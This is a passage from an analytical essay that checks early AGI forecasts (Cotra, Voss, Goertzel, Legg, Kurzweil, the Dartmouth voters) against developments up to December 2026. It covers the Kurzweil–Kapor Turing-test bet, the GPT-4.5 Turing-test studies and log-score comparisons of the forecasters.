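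| A brain-like network trained on medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-like network trained on long tasks | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low. "Short", "medium" and "long" refer to how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has improved the network. Short means up to about 17 minutes, medium up to 12 days, and long up to 32 years. For the evolutionary estimate, she assumed that the average ancestor had the computing power of a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time.

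Cotra then estimated how quickly this much computing would become affordable. She assumed that prices would halve about every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two or three years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. The model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 47% before 2050. She rounded the median to 2050.

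Yudkowsky thought this repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity. He expected researchers to find a method that needed less computing power long before anyone carried out Cotra's plan. He also thought it wrong to treat new ideas as steadily reducing the computing power the old method needed, because AI had not progressed that way. He said this assumption led to the absurd conclusion that someone using the techniques of 2006 could have played Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat a top professional in 2016.

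Cotra's defenders answered that her estimate was meant partly as a loose upper limit. If people can afford to build AI by brute force in a certain year, they will probably have built it by then, either that way or by a cheaper one. This is a sensible use of an estimate that is probably too high, and Cotra had written that the model would underestimate the long-run chances of AI because it left out other routes to it. But she also used 2050 as a central estimate, after weighing reasons to think it too early against reasons to think it too late, and a date can't easily serve as both a median and an upper limit.

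*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that by 2026 most of Cotra's assumptions had held up well, but her date looked about twenty years too late. She was close on spending and chip prices. Her large error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%.

Her main evidence had been a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the best image-recognition network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had in 2012 to reach the same performance. The computation needed had therefore halved about every 16 months. Cotra used a slower rate, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than on general abilities. Later research found that progress was about ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones. She had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of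 the model.

That mistake and a few smaller ones lowered the estimated growth in effective compute (actual computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) from 10.7-fold to 3.6-fold a year. A trillion-fold increase in effective compute takes about 22 years at the lower rate and 12 at the higher one. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's rates into a related model by Tom Davidson, which moved its forecast from 2043 to 2030.

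The biological estimates mattered much less. According to the same post, the result would barely change if only the most plausible estimate were kept, which assumes a human brain that needs hours or days to learn from a task. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a tenfold error in the computation required shifts the date by only about a year. Kurzweil's formula was similarly insensitive to his estimate of the brain. Uncertainty about the right number is therefore a weaker objection to both forecasts, provided that the estimates are not wrong by a vast factor and growth continues.

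Yudkowsky's prediction of a new approach had not come true by 2026. The leading systems were still based on neural networks, although companies had improved them, for example by training them to reason at length before answering. He had also suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT, trained as GPT was in 2021, would not get much beyond GPT-3. GPT-3's successors went far beyond it, but engineers had also changed how they were trained, so this isn't a clean test. As an illustration, he had mentioned a technique he did not expect to succeed, dividing a network into many "experts" and using only a few at a time. It became common in large models.

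Yudkowsky was right, though, that Cotra's date was too late and that she would underestimate how hard people would look for methods that needed less computation. Part of the dispute is about whether threefold yearly gains within neural networks count as new methods. If they count as ordinary progress, Cotra had the right model and one badly wrong number. If they count as the unpredictable growth of knowledge, her error is an example of the problem Yudkowsky described.

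Models based on training compute now give central dates in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. It treats computing trends as real evidence because they reflect the economics of hardware, but recommends that independent groups test the models as thoroughly as economists and climate scientists test theirs. Crox's result of 2030 is not such a test, because he used growth rates measured after Cotra made her forecast. Nobody in 2005 had a measured rate of algorithmic progress in general AI. Cotra had fifteen more years of data, and her estimate of that rate was still wrong by enough to move the date by more than a decade.

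## How had the 2005 dates turned out by the end of 2026?

By December 2026, every date that Peter Voss and Ben Goertzel had given for their own companies had passed, and neither had built human-level AI. Goertzel's date of 2020 for anyone to build it had also passed. Shane Legg's average date of 2028 and Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029 were still ahead. AI had become so capable that informed people disagreed about whether it had already reached human level.

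| Forecaster | Made | Criterion | Date given | Condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voss, for his company | December 2005 | Human-level learning and understanding | 2008–2011 | None | Expired, wrong |
| Voss, for anyone | December 2005 | The same | Before the end of 2015 | None | Expired, wrong |
| Goertzel | December 2005 | AGI | 2008–2013 | A small, brilliant team with a good design | Expired; he says the money never came |
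| Novamente's plan | By June 2006 | Human-level AI; last milestone is abstract reasoning in complex English | About 2012; 2014 at the latest | Proper funding | Expired; condition not met |
| Goertzel | 2006 | A positive Singularity | 2016 | A real effort | Expired; condition too vague to check |
| Goertzel, for anyone | Early 2007 | Powerful AGI | 2020 | A concerted funding effort | Expired; arguably wrong |
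| Legg | December 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Most likely 2025, mean 2028 | None | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | A demanding Turing test | 2029 | None | Open |
| AGI-09 participants (median) | March 2009 | Turing test | 50% chance by 2040 | None | Machines have passed short versions |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | None | Open |
| Most voters at Dartmouth | July 2006 | Every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056, or never | None | Open |
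| Bainbridge's contributors (median) | Published 2005 | Ability to build an equivalent of the brain | 2085 | None | Open |

### What happened to the two companies

Voss's forecasts are the simplest to judge because he attached no conditions. In 2008, the earliest year in which he thought his company might succeed, he launched Smart Action, which used Adaptive AI's technology to answer telephone calls for other companies. The Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Peter Voss* describes the product as an automated phone system "with a brain". But answering calls is only one kind of task, and Voss had promised a machine that could learn any kind.

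Voss ran Smart Action until 2013 and then founded AGI Innovations, which resumed work on Adaptive AI's engine. This led in 2017 to Aigo, a personal assistant that has a long-term memory and learns from its conversations. Voss had thought in 2005 that nothing fundamental was left to invent, but by 2017 he had useful products and still no machine that could study a subject as a person does.

Voss told Futurism that the general research had "essentially halted", so he could fairly say that the phone business took time away from it. That may excuse the date he gave for his own company, but not the other date, which covered everybody.

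Novamente fell behind schedule long before its final deadline. Its 2006 plan called for an AI equivalent to a young child by 2009 at the latest. In his 2009 talk, which The New Atlantis reported live, Goertzel used a scene from the virtual world Second Life to explain how ambiguous ordinary language is. The scene showed two programmers' characters playing with a dog. The reporter was surprised that he spent so long on a problem from "A.I. 101", and Goertzel ended by asking the audience for money and programmers.

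Much of Novamente's design survived in Goertzel's later projects. His current system, Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, as he explains in Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*. Novamente also combined logical reasoning with evolutionary learning. He also founded SingularityNET, a platform for running AI on many computers without a central owner. In 2026 he was still trying to reach human-level AI, twenty-five years after he started on Novamente.

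### Does the funding condition protect Goertzel's dates?

Novamente never got the funding that its plan assumed, so its failure to reach human-level AI by 2014 doesn't show that the plan was wrong. But some of Goertzel's forecasts can still be tested.

Goertzel's estimate for the first stage of the plan can be checked because it didn't depend on new money. In early 2007, he estimated that his three full-time staff could finish the artificial infant between mid-2009 and mid-2010. In the autumn of 2009, however, he was showing people a virtual dog. This suggests that even the part he could estimate took longer than he expected, but it isn't conclusive, because he still had a few months left and his staff may have had to do paid work.

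The forecast for 2020 is easier to test, because it depended only on a concerted effort to fund the work, not on Novamente. By 2020 DeepMind and OpenAI had both spent years working towards AGI, with budgets many times the $10 million a year that Goertzel had called ample. They had impressive systems, but nothing that most people would have called AGI. Goertzel could reply that they spent the money on neural networks rather than the kind of design he had in mind, but his original statement was not limited to that kind of design. If the forecast applied only when the right design was funded, it would be little more than a prediction that AGI will arrive once somebody finds out how to build it.

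Money also became less scarce for Goertzel himself. In late 2024 SingularityNET was offering more than $1 million in grants to outside developers, according to TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*. He had once said that $1.5 million a year might be enough for "amazing results" within three years. This only hints that money was not the main obstacle, because the grants were for other people and not steady salaries for his own team.

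To make the forecast properly testable, Goertzel would have had to name an amount of funding, a date by which the team would have it, and a result outsiders could recognise.

### Legg's forecast

Legg's most likely year for AGI was 2025, but his 90% range ran to 2036. According to the news site Aigazine's description of his chart, the total probability passes 50% in the late 2020s. His forecast therefore implied slightly less than an even chance that AGI would exist by December 2026, so its absence then would not show that he was wrong.

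He has since explained more exactly what he means by AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarises an interview in which he described two levels:

- Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. He gives it a 50% chance by 2028.
- Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

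He also proposed a test for the first level. The system would have to pass a large set of typical human tasks, and then teams with full access to its workings would have to search for weak points for months and find none. Without this search, a company could train a system to do well on the listed tasks and little else.

Legg did not define "roughly human level" in 2009. If he meant minimal AGI, he has kept the same date for seventeen years, but if he meant full AGI, his date has moved from 2028 to somewhere between 2031 and 2034.

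### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

Kurzweil's date has clearer rules because he bet on it. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet. According to *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stakes go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

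Turing left most details of his test open, so the two men wrote their own. KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the procedure:

1. A committee of three chooses three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the machine and whom the judges must not know. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat on the committee or name someone to fill it, and the third member is neutral.
2. Each judge interviews the machine and each of the foils by text for two hours. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all.
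3. Each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine. The machine has to fool at least two of the three judges.
4. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The machine's median rank has to equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the foils.

The machine must meet both requirements. The machine and the foils may invent life stories. The judges and foils must be people as they were in 2001, without implants, genetic enhancement or help from an outside computer, so a judge can't use an AI to identify the machine.

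A computer that imitated a person perfectly could still fail the test. Suppose the judges cannot tell the candidates apart, so they rank them at random and call the one they rank last the machine. The computer would then pass about 56% of the time, because the foils are competing for the same ranks. A session has at least three such trials. The rules don't specify how many the computer must pass, but if it had to pass three out of three, its chance would be only about 18%. Kurzweil could be right about the technology and still lose the bet through bad luck. He can, however, ask for tests before the final one in 2029 if he pays for them.

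In an essay on the same site, *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor pointed out that the machine would have to communicate by text at least as well as a person. He doubted that it could, because so much of what people talk about comes from having a body, living among other people and feeling emotions.

In 2014 the organisers of a London event announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the program lacking, published his own conversation with it, and expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

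### The experiment with GPT-4.5

Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a much better experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Judges chatted by text with a person and an AI program at the same time, then picked which one they thought was human. They picked GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, over the real person 73% of the time.

The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, who took turns as judge and as the human being judged. They produced 1,023 usable games. Each lasted up to five minutes, and a typical game contained eight messages. The programs won as follows:

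| Program | Games in which judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, playing a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, told only to seem human | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, told only to seem human | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told only to seem human | 21% |

The character was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without the instructions, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from well above 50% to well below it. ELIZA was included to check that the judges weren't just guessing. If they had been, it would also have won about half its games.

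Five minutes is short, so the two researchers repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations and reported the results in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used its successor, GPT-5. Judges picked GPT-5 over the human in 59% of its games and LLaMa over the human in 56%, while ELIZA's rate dropped to 17%. LLaMa had won 65% of its five-minute games against similar participants. Longer conversations may have helped the judges, but LLaMa's drop is small enough to be chance.

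GPT-4.5 could win more than half the time because judges compare each candidate with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and it fitted their idea of a person better than many real people did. Jones and Bergen note that the human players might have done equally well if someone had told them to act like a nineteen-year-old who uses slang.

The judges' methods also matter for the bet. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about human experience were among the least effective, probably because the models had learned from huge amounts of writing about love, weather and other things people experience. This weakens Kapor's argument, at least in short conversations. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried standard tricks for making a language model ignore its instructions.

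Three carefully chosen judges with two hours per candidate would have time to teach a candidate an unfamiliar game and see how it improved, or to return after ninety minutes to a detail of its life story. They would also look for knowledge that no ordinary person has. In the experiment, lack of knowledge was one of the better clues that a candidate was human, so a machine has to pretend to be ignorant as well as friendly.

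The bet was still open in December 2026. In September 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave an 85% chance that an AI would meet the bet's terms before 2030 (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020). Kurzweil was probably the favourite, but the experiment with GPT-4.5 had not won him the bet.

### What AI could do in late 2026

Kurzweil wrote in his 2005 book, as quoted by AI Impacts, that passing the Turing test indicates "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". The AI of 2026 was easy to distinguish from people, partly because it was much better than people at some things.

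On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. A computer could check it line by line, and the community that maintains the checking software certified it the next day. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists several other results from the same ten days, including conjectures that a 16-year-old settled with AI on her laptop. People still chose the problems, supplied the first strategies and worked out what the answers meant.

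In software, AI agents could often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The research group METR measures this by timing human experts on a task and checking how often a model succeeds at it. In April 2026 the best model could do tasks that take experts 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. By 8 May METR had tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Stronger models followed later in the year.

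AI also did well at medical diagnosis. In a study Microsoft published in October 2026, the company's system diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, and was right more often than general physicians. The study tested only part of a doctor's work, because a simulated patient doesn't need anyone to examine a swollen abdomen or notice that they are frightened.

These abilities would score quite differently under the various 2005 criteria. AI could do a large part of the work of computer programmers and paralegals, two of Nilsson's 22 sample jobs. But a system without a body could do at most 14 of the 22, because the other eight need hands. That might count as "most" of the jobs, but not all.

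Robots had improved, but no machine could yet go into an unfamiliar house and do whatever a roofer's helper or home health aide does. The contrast with mathematics would have surprised AI researchers as recently as 2023. In a survey that year, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents gave all but six of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Two of the exceptions were solving a famous open problem such as the Riemann hypothesis and wiring a house. By 2026 AI had helped solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but people still employed electricians to wire houses.

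Reliability was the other big gap. A model that succeeds on 80% of tasks is very useful to a programmer who checks its work. But if a job takes ten such tasks in a row and nobody corrects the mistakes, the chance of completing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The real figure may be higher, because agents can often notice their own errors and try again, but an employer would still want to know which results to trust.

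Whether AI had met Voss's criterion by the end of 2026 is less clear. His machine had to be ready to "hit the books" without a teacher. The AI of 2026 could read a manual it had never seen and use it straight away, which meets a generous version of the criterion. A stricter version would also require the machine to remember what worked last month and gradually get better at the job, as an apprentice does. AI models did not clearly meet that version, because they still did most of their lasting learning in training runs that engineers organised.

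By the end of 2026, machines had not met the 1956 standard of every aspect of intelligence, because they fell short in physical skill and in learning independently over many months. For the same reason, they were not functionally equivalent to the brain, if that means doing everything a brain does. If it means only doing comparable intellectual work, whether they qualified depends on how large an exception people will tolerate.

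### Has human-level AI arrived?

Four researchers at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a comment for the journal *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson, who described the comment for their university, they think critics demand more from machines than from people. No person knows everything or can do every job, but we still consider people generally intelligent.

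The four set out three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at a school olympiad and solving PhD-level problems in several subjects. The third is revolutionary discovery. They thought the leading models had reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would exclude almost all humans. They made this argument before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

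They also answered several objections, including that language models make things up and lack bodies. They replied that people have false memories and biases, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not make him less intelligent. The comparison with Hawking works well as a point about intelligence, but it doesn't help with Nilsson's test, which includes physical jobs he could not have done, such as roofer's helper.

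The argument about errors seems weaker. People make mistakes, but a competent accountant's are fairly predictable, so an office can plan around them. A system that solves a research problem and then fails at something easy is harder to substitute for a person, even if its average score is higher. This is why Legg's test gives people months to look for weak points.

In September 2026, executives at Nvidia and OpenAI also declared that AGI had arrived, but other leaders of AI companies disagreed or were slightly more cautious. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company might have an AGI-level system internally by the end of the year (ZN.ua, *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*). Google DeepMind described AGI as close that September (Constantin 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

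DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in October that AGI was still two to three years away. He uses the term to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026). 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that his company still had several technical limits to overcome. Hassabis runs a leading AI laboratory and could gain a good deal from announcing AGI, so his statement that it had not yet arrived carries some weight.

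Other sceptics doubted that the main approach, scaling up language models, would ever produce human-level AI. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said in early 2025 that it would not, and Fortune (2025) reported that more than three quarters of academics in a survey had similar doubts. In the nearly two years since, AI has done many things that sceptics did not expect. But companies have also added new training methods, so a critic of pure scaling could say that this progress required more than scaling.

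Legg was right in 2009 that people would argue about whether AGI had arrived, but that disagreement doesn't show whether the sceptics are mistaken. If the standard is ordinary conversation and written expert work, one can reasonably say that human-level AI exists. If the standard is all the intellectual work that humans can do, the systems of December 2026 could do a large share of it but were not reliable enough at the rest.

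### What forecasters expected next

Kurzweil was still giving 2029 in September 2026, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. The date had seemed extreme in 2005, but he said in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* that it was starting to look like "a conservative view". In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he said that the most important step, putting language and purpose into a machine, had "already been done".

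Goertzel has pushed back his dates for AGI as time has passed. In December 2005 he thought it would take three to eight years. In late 2024 he told TechRadar it would take three to five. He considered a breakthrough in 2026 possible but not probable, and his best guess was 2027 or 2028. In a 2026 debate with Shapira he gave 2029, so his latest range is roughly 2027 to 2029. He does not expect larger language models to be enough, and told Electronic Specifier that the breakthrough would more likely come from other designs, including his own.

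His short range deserves more attention now than it did in 2005, because many people with different designs and much larger budgets give similar dates. His own record gives little reason to trust it, since he also expected success within a few years about twenty years ago.

Surveys of larger groups give later dates. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A smaller group surveyed a year before had put the 50% date at 2060, so the date became thirteen years earlier in one year, soon after ChatGPT came out.

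The answers still depended heavily on how the question was asked. They implied a wait of 17 years when the researchers asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, but 34 years when they asked how likely the machines were by certain years. As in the 2016 survey, the date for automating every occupation was much later, at 2116. The 2047 figure is therefore an average of answers that might have differed by decades if the question had been asked differently.

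The Forecasting Research Institute put a more exact question to its panel in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 2047.

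These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't lowers the experts' probability of AGI by 2050 from 50% to about 40% and moves their overall median to the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers.

The dates are so late partly because of the word "every". A system could beat almost all lawyers, programmers and analysts and still fall short of the standard because of one occupation that depends on long personal relationships. Legg's minimal AGI only has to match what most people can do. A panellist could agree with him that it has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and still choose 2050 for the institute's question.

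The panel may also have underestimated the pace of progress. Its members expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of 3 to 3.5 hours with 80% reliability, but Mythos had reached that range before the survey closed. The experts gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared recent forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

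That record covers short forecasts about fairly specific abilities, and it may not carry over to a standard as broad as the institute's. Still, it is a reason to treat 2050 as a late estimate rather than a neutral one. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the share of the panel's experts who thought the most likely outcome for 2040 was an AI as important as electricity also rose, from 38% to 53%.

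## Did developers or academic experts judge better?

In late 2026 people still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived, so its arrival date can't settle who judged better. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said the AGI era had begun, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cited the model when he said AGI was here. If they were right, Shane Legg's most likely year, 2025, was almost exactly correct. But according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story, Legg thought the announcements premature. He doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

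Legg, who had predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI's arrival, now denied that it had arrived. He had some reason to play down OpenAI's model because he works for a competitor, but calling it AGI would have let him say that his forecast had come true.

### Scoring a forecast that is still open

If a forecaster assigns probabilities to future dates, anyone can calculate in advance how the forecast will score under each outcome. The usual measure is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In base 2, a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of 100% scores 0, one who gave it 50% scores −1, and one who gave it 25% scores −2. A forecaster who scores one point higher than another therefore gave the outcome twice as much probability.

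Forecasters do best under this rule by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected score of −0.88 if they say 70%. Saying 99% lowers the expected score to −2.0, because the penalty for being wrong at 99% is so large.

The rule heavily penalizes people who give a date without a probability. Peter Voss said in 2005 that AGI would arrive in less than ten years. If he meant that literally, he gave no probability to anything later, and his score is minus infinity. He was presumably less sure, but he never said how sure he was, so anyone who scores him has to guess.

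Although AGI has not arrived, we can also compare forecasters by how much of their probability they put on dates that have already passed. Someone who gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2020 had put only 20% on it arriving later or never.

### Legg and the Dartmouth voters

Legg's forecast is the easiest of the developers' to score because he gave a distribution. He later described it as log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so long delays are more likely than they would be on an ordinary bell curve. Counting from the start of 2010, his mean of 2028 is 18 years away and his mode of 2025 is 15. In a log-normal distribution with parameters μ and σ,

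mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) and mode = e^(μ − σ²)

Dividing the mean by the mode gives 18/15 = e^(1.5σ²), so σ is about 0.35. The median, e^μ, is then 16.9 years, which falls at the end of 2026. As a check, this curve puts 89% of the probability between 2018 and 2036, close to the 90% Legg gave that period.

The Dartmouth voters of 2006 gave no probabilities. If we treat their vote shares as probabilities, for illustration only, the 3 votes out of 123 for "between 11 and 25 years" become a 2.4% chance of arrival in 2017–2031.

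| AGI arrives | Probability, Legg | Probability, voters | Score, Legg | Score, voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2031 | 0.768 | 0.024 | −0.4 | −5.4 |
| 2032–2056 | 0.225 | 0.114 | −2.2 | −3.1 |
| After 2056, or never | 0.002 | 0.813 | −9.2 | −0.3 |

If AGI arrives by 2031, Legg will have given the outcome about 31 times as much probability as the voters did. If it arrives in the following 25 years, he will have given that outcome twice as much probability as they did. If it arrives later or never, the voters will have given that outcome nearly 500 times as much probability as he did.

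Who is ahead so far depends heavily on the disputed definition of AGI. If AGI has not arrived, the voters lead slightly, by 0.9 points, because by the end of 2026 half of Legg's probability was on dates that had passed, compared with about 6.5% of theirs. If Brockman and Huang are right that it has, it arrived in the 2017–2031 period and Legg leads by five points.

Legg is also more optimistic now than his old curve implies. Half of the curve's probability fell on years that have already passed. With those years excluded, the curve gives a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, but Legg still says 50% for what he calls minimal AGI. Either progress since 2009 has encouraged him, or minimal AGI is easier than what he had in mind then.

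### What the comparison leaves out

Legg made his forecast more than three years after the Dartmouth vote, when he already knew how much graphics cards were speeding up neural networks. His criterion was also easier to meet than the voters', so a machine could well fulfill his forecast without settling theirs.

Treating votes as probabilities can also make the voters look more certain than they were. If all 123 had thought there was a 45% chance of such machines by 2056, each would have picked one of the late answers as more likely, and those answers would have received 100% of the vote. They actually received 81%, and many of the people who chose them may have been quite unsure.

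Legg's score for a late arrival is also unreliable, because it depends on the far end of a log-normal curve, which he probably didn't think about much. The curve gives only a 0.6% chance that AGI comes after 2050, while he gave 10% in his 2011 interview.

The most serious problem is that Legg was chosen for the comparison with hindsight. People still read his old blog because he co-founded DeepMind and his date now looks plausible. A reader in 2009 would have had no reason to choose him over Voss or Ben Goertzel. Even calling him a developer involves some hindsight. The comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* show that when he published the forecast, he was doing academic research in neuroscience at University College London, under Peter Dayan. He had previously worked for Goertzel, and he started DeepMind the following year.

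Inside knowledge of AGI projects wasn't needed to reach this date either. Tim Tyler, a reader, commented on the post that his own estimate from October 2008 gave the same year as Legg's.

### Including the developers who were wrong

A fairer test is to imagine someone in 2009 who couldn't tell which developer to believe and so weighted Voss, Goertzel and Legg equally. The worst case is that Voss and Goertzel had put all their probability on dates before 2021, though Goertzel would object that his dates depended on funding.

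If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, this pool will be well behind the voters. It put 83% of its probability on dates that will have passed, and the voters gave nearly six times as much probability to AGI not having arrived by then. But Legg's forecast, which makes up a third of the pool, is enough by itself to give the pool a 26% chance of arrival in 2017–2031, over ten times the voters' figure. Developers who were completely wrong lower the pool's score only by reducing the weight on better forecasts. There would have to be about 31 developers for every one with Legg's forecast before the pool did as badly as the voters on that period.

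Nobody knows how many AGI researchers there were. Legg told a reader that most of the ones he knew had almost no internet presence and avoided mentioning AGI in their papers for fear of being "labelled a crank". Their private dates could have been more or less accurate than the published ones.

The forecasts of the 21 people questioned at the AGI conference in 2009 make the developers' side look less extreme. Straight lines drawn between their median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI passing the Turing test give probabilities of about 25% for 2017–2031, 36% for 2032–2056 and 32% for later or never. The scores for these outcomes would be −2.0, −1.5 and −1.7 respectively. None of these is very good, but all are much better than Legg's −9.2 or the voters' −5.4.

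A vague forecast can be similarly safe. John McCarthy's range of five to 500 years, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and counted from 2006, would score −2.3, −2.7 and −1.0. This would beat the Dartmouth voters in two of the three cases, although the range seems too wide to have been useful for planning.

The best comparison of developers with academics comes from slightly after the period, when Müller and Bostrom asked both for probabilities in the same words in 2012 and 2013. The same straight-line method turns their medians into these rough figures:

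| Machines can do most human professions | AGI conference attendees | Most cited AI authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2031 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 2032–2056 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| After 2056, or never | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Whatever happens, the two groups will finish within about 0.6 points of each other. The factor of 31 has shrunk to 1.5. Their mean dates for a 50% chance were almost identical, 2073 for the AGI attendees and 2072 for the cited authors, because a few people in each group gave very late years. Both groups' medians are somewhat too early because Müller and Bostrom left out anyone who answered "never".

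By this measure, the AGI attendees as a group were only slightly bolder than the leading academics, and they will score slightly better if machines reach this level by 2031. Company heads gave the dates that were badly wrong, and the very lopsided distribution came from a vote that did not ask for probabilities.

### Right about the date, the driver or the design

A forecaster can also be right about the date for the wrong reason. When AGI will arrive, what will drive progress towards it, and which design will work are separate claims. Kurzweil may turn out to be right about 2029 and was broadly right that computing would matter, but he expected engineers to get the design from models of the brain's regions. Voss was wrong about the date, and wrong that existing ideas on an ordinary PC were nearly enough. McCarthy was right that new ideas were needed but spent decades working on logic-based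 AI.

Legg did best on what would drive progress, and he was partly right about the design. He expected researchers to develop a powerful generative model, as a substitute for the cortex, from "deep belief networks", "slow feature analysis" and other methods. Language models are generative models, and companies train them further with rewards, much as he had suggested. However, most of the methods he listed had little to do with language models, and researchers stopped using deep belief networks within a few years.

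At the end of 2011, he also said he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, sound processing, movement and language. Perhaps the closest match was Gato, which his company published in 2022. Its single network played video games, described pictures, held conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm, but it did not process sound. If Gato counts, his date was about three years too early.

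There is little sign that developers as a group knew more about the design than academics did. Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose any number of approaches that might contribute most to human-level machines. Across all four groups, the most popular were:

- cognitive science (48%)
- integrated cognitive architectures, which combine separate components for abilities such as memory and reasoning (42%)
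- algorithms discovered by neuroscientists (42%)
- artificial neural networks (40%)
- faster hardware (37%)
- large datasets (36%)

The bottom three of these were the main ingredients of the AI that followed, and the groups didn't differ significantly on any of them. The only approach they differed on was whole brain emulation, which has contributed nothing important so far. Carl Shulman challenged Legg in 2009 over his low opinion of cognitive science, but that opinion looks better than the majority's view.

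### Kurzweil's record on other predictions

Kurzweil's forecast for the Turing test is still open, so one might judge him by predictions that have come due. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, contains many for 2009, but assessors disagree widely about how accurate they were.

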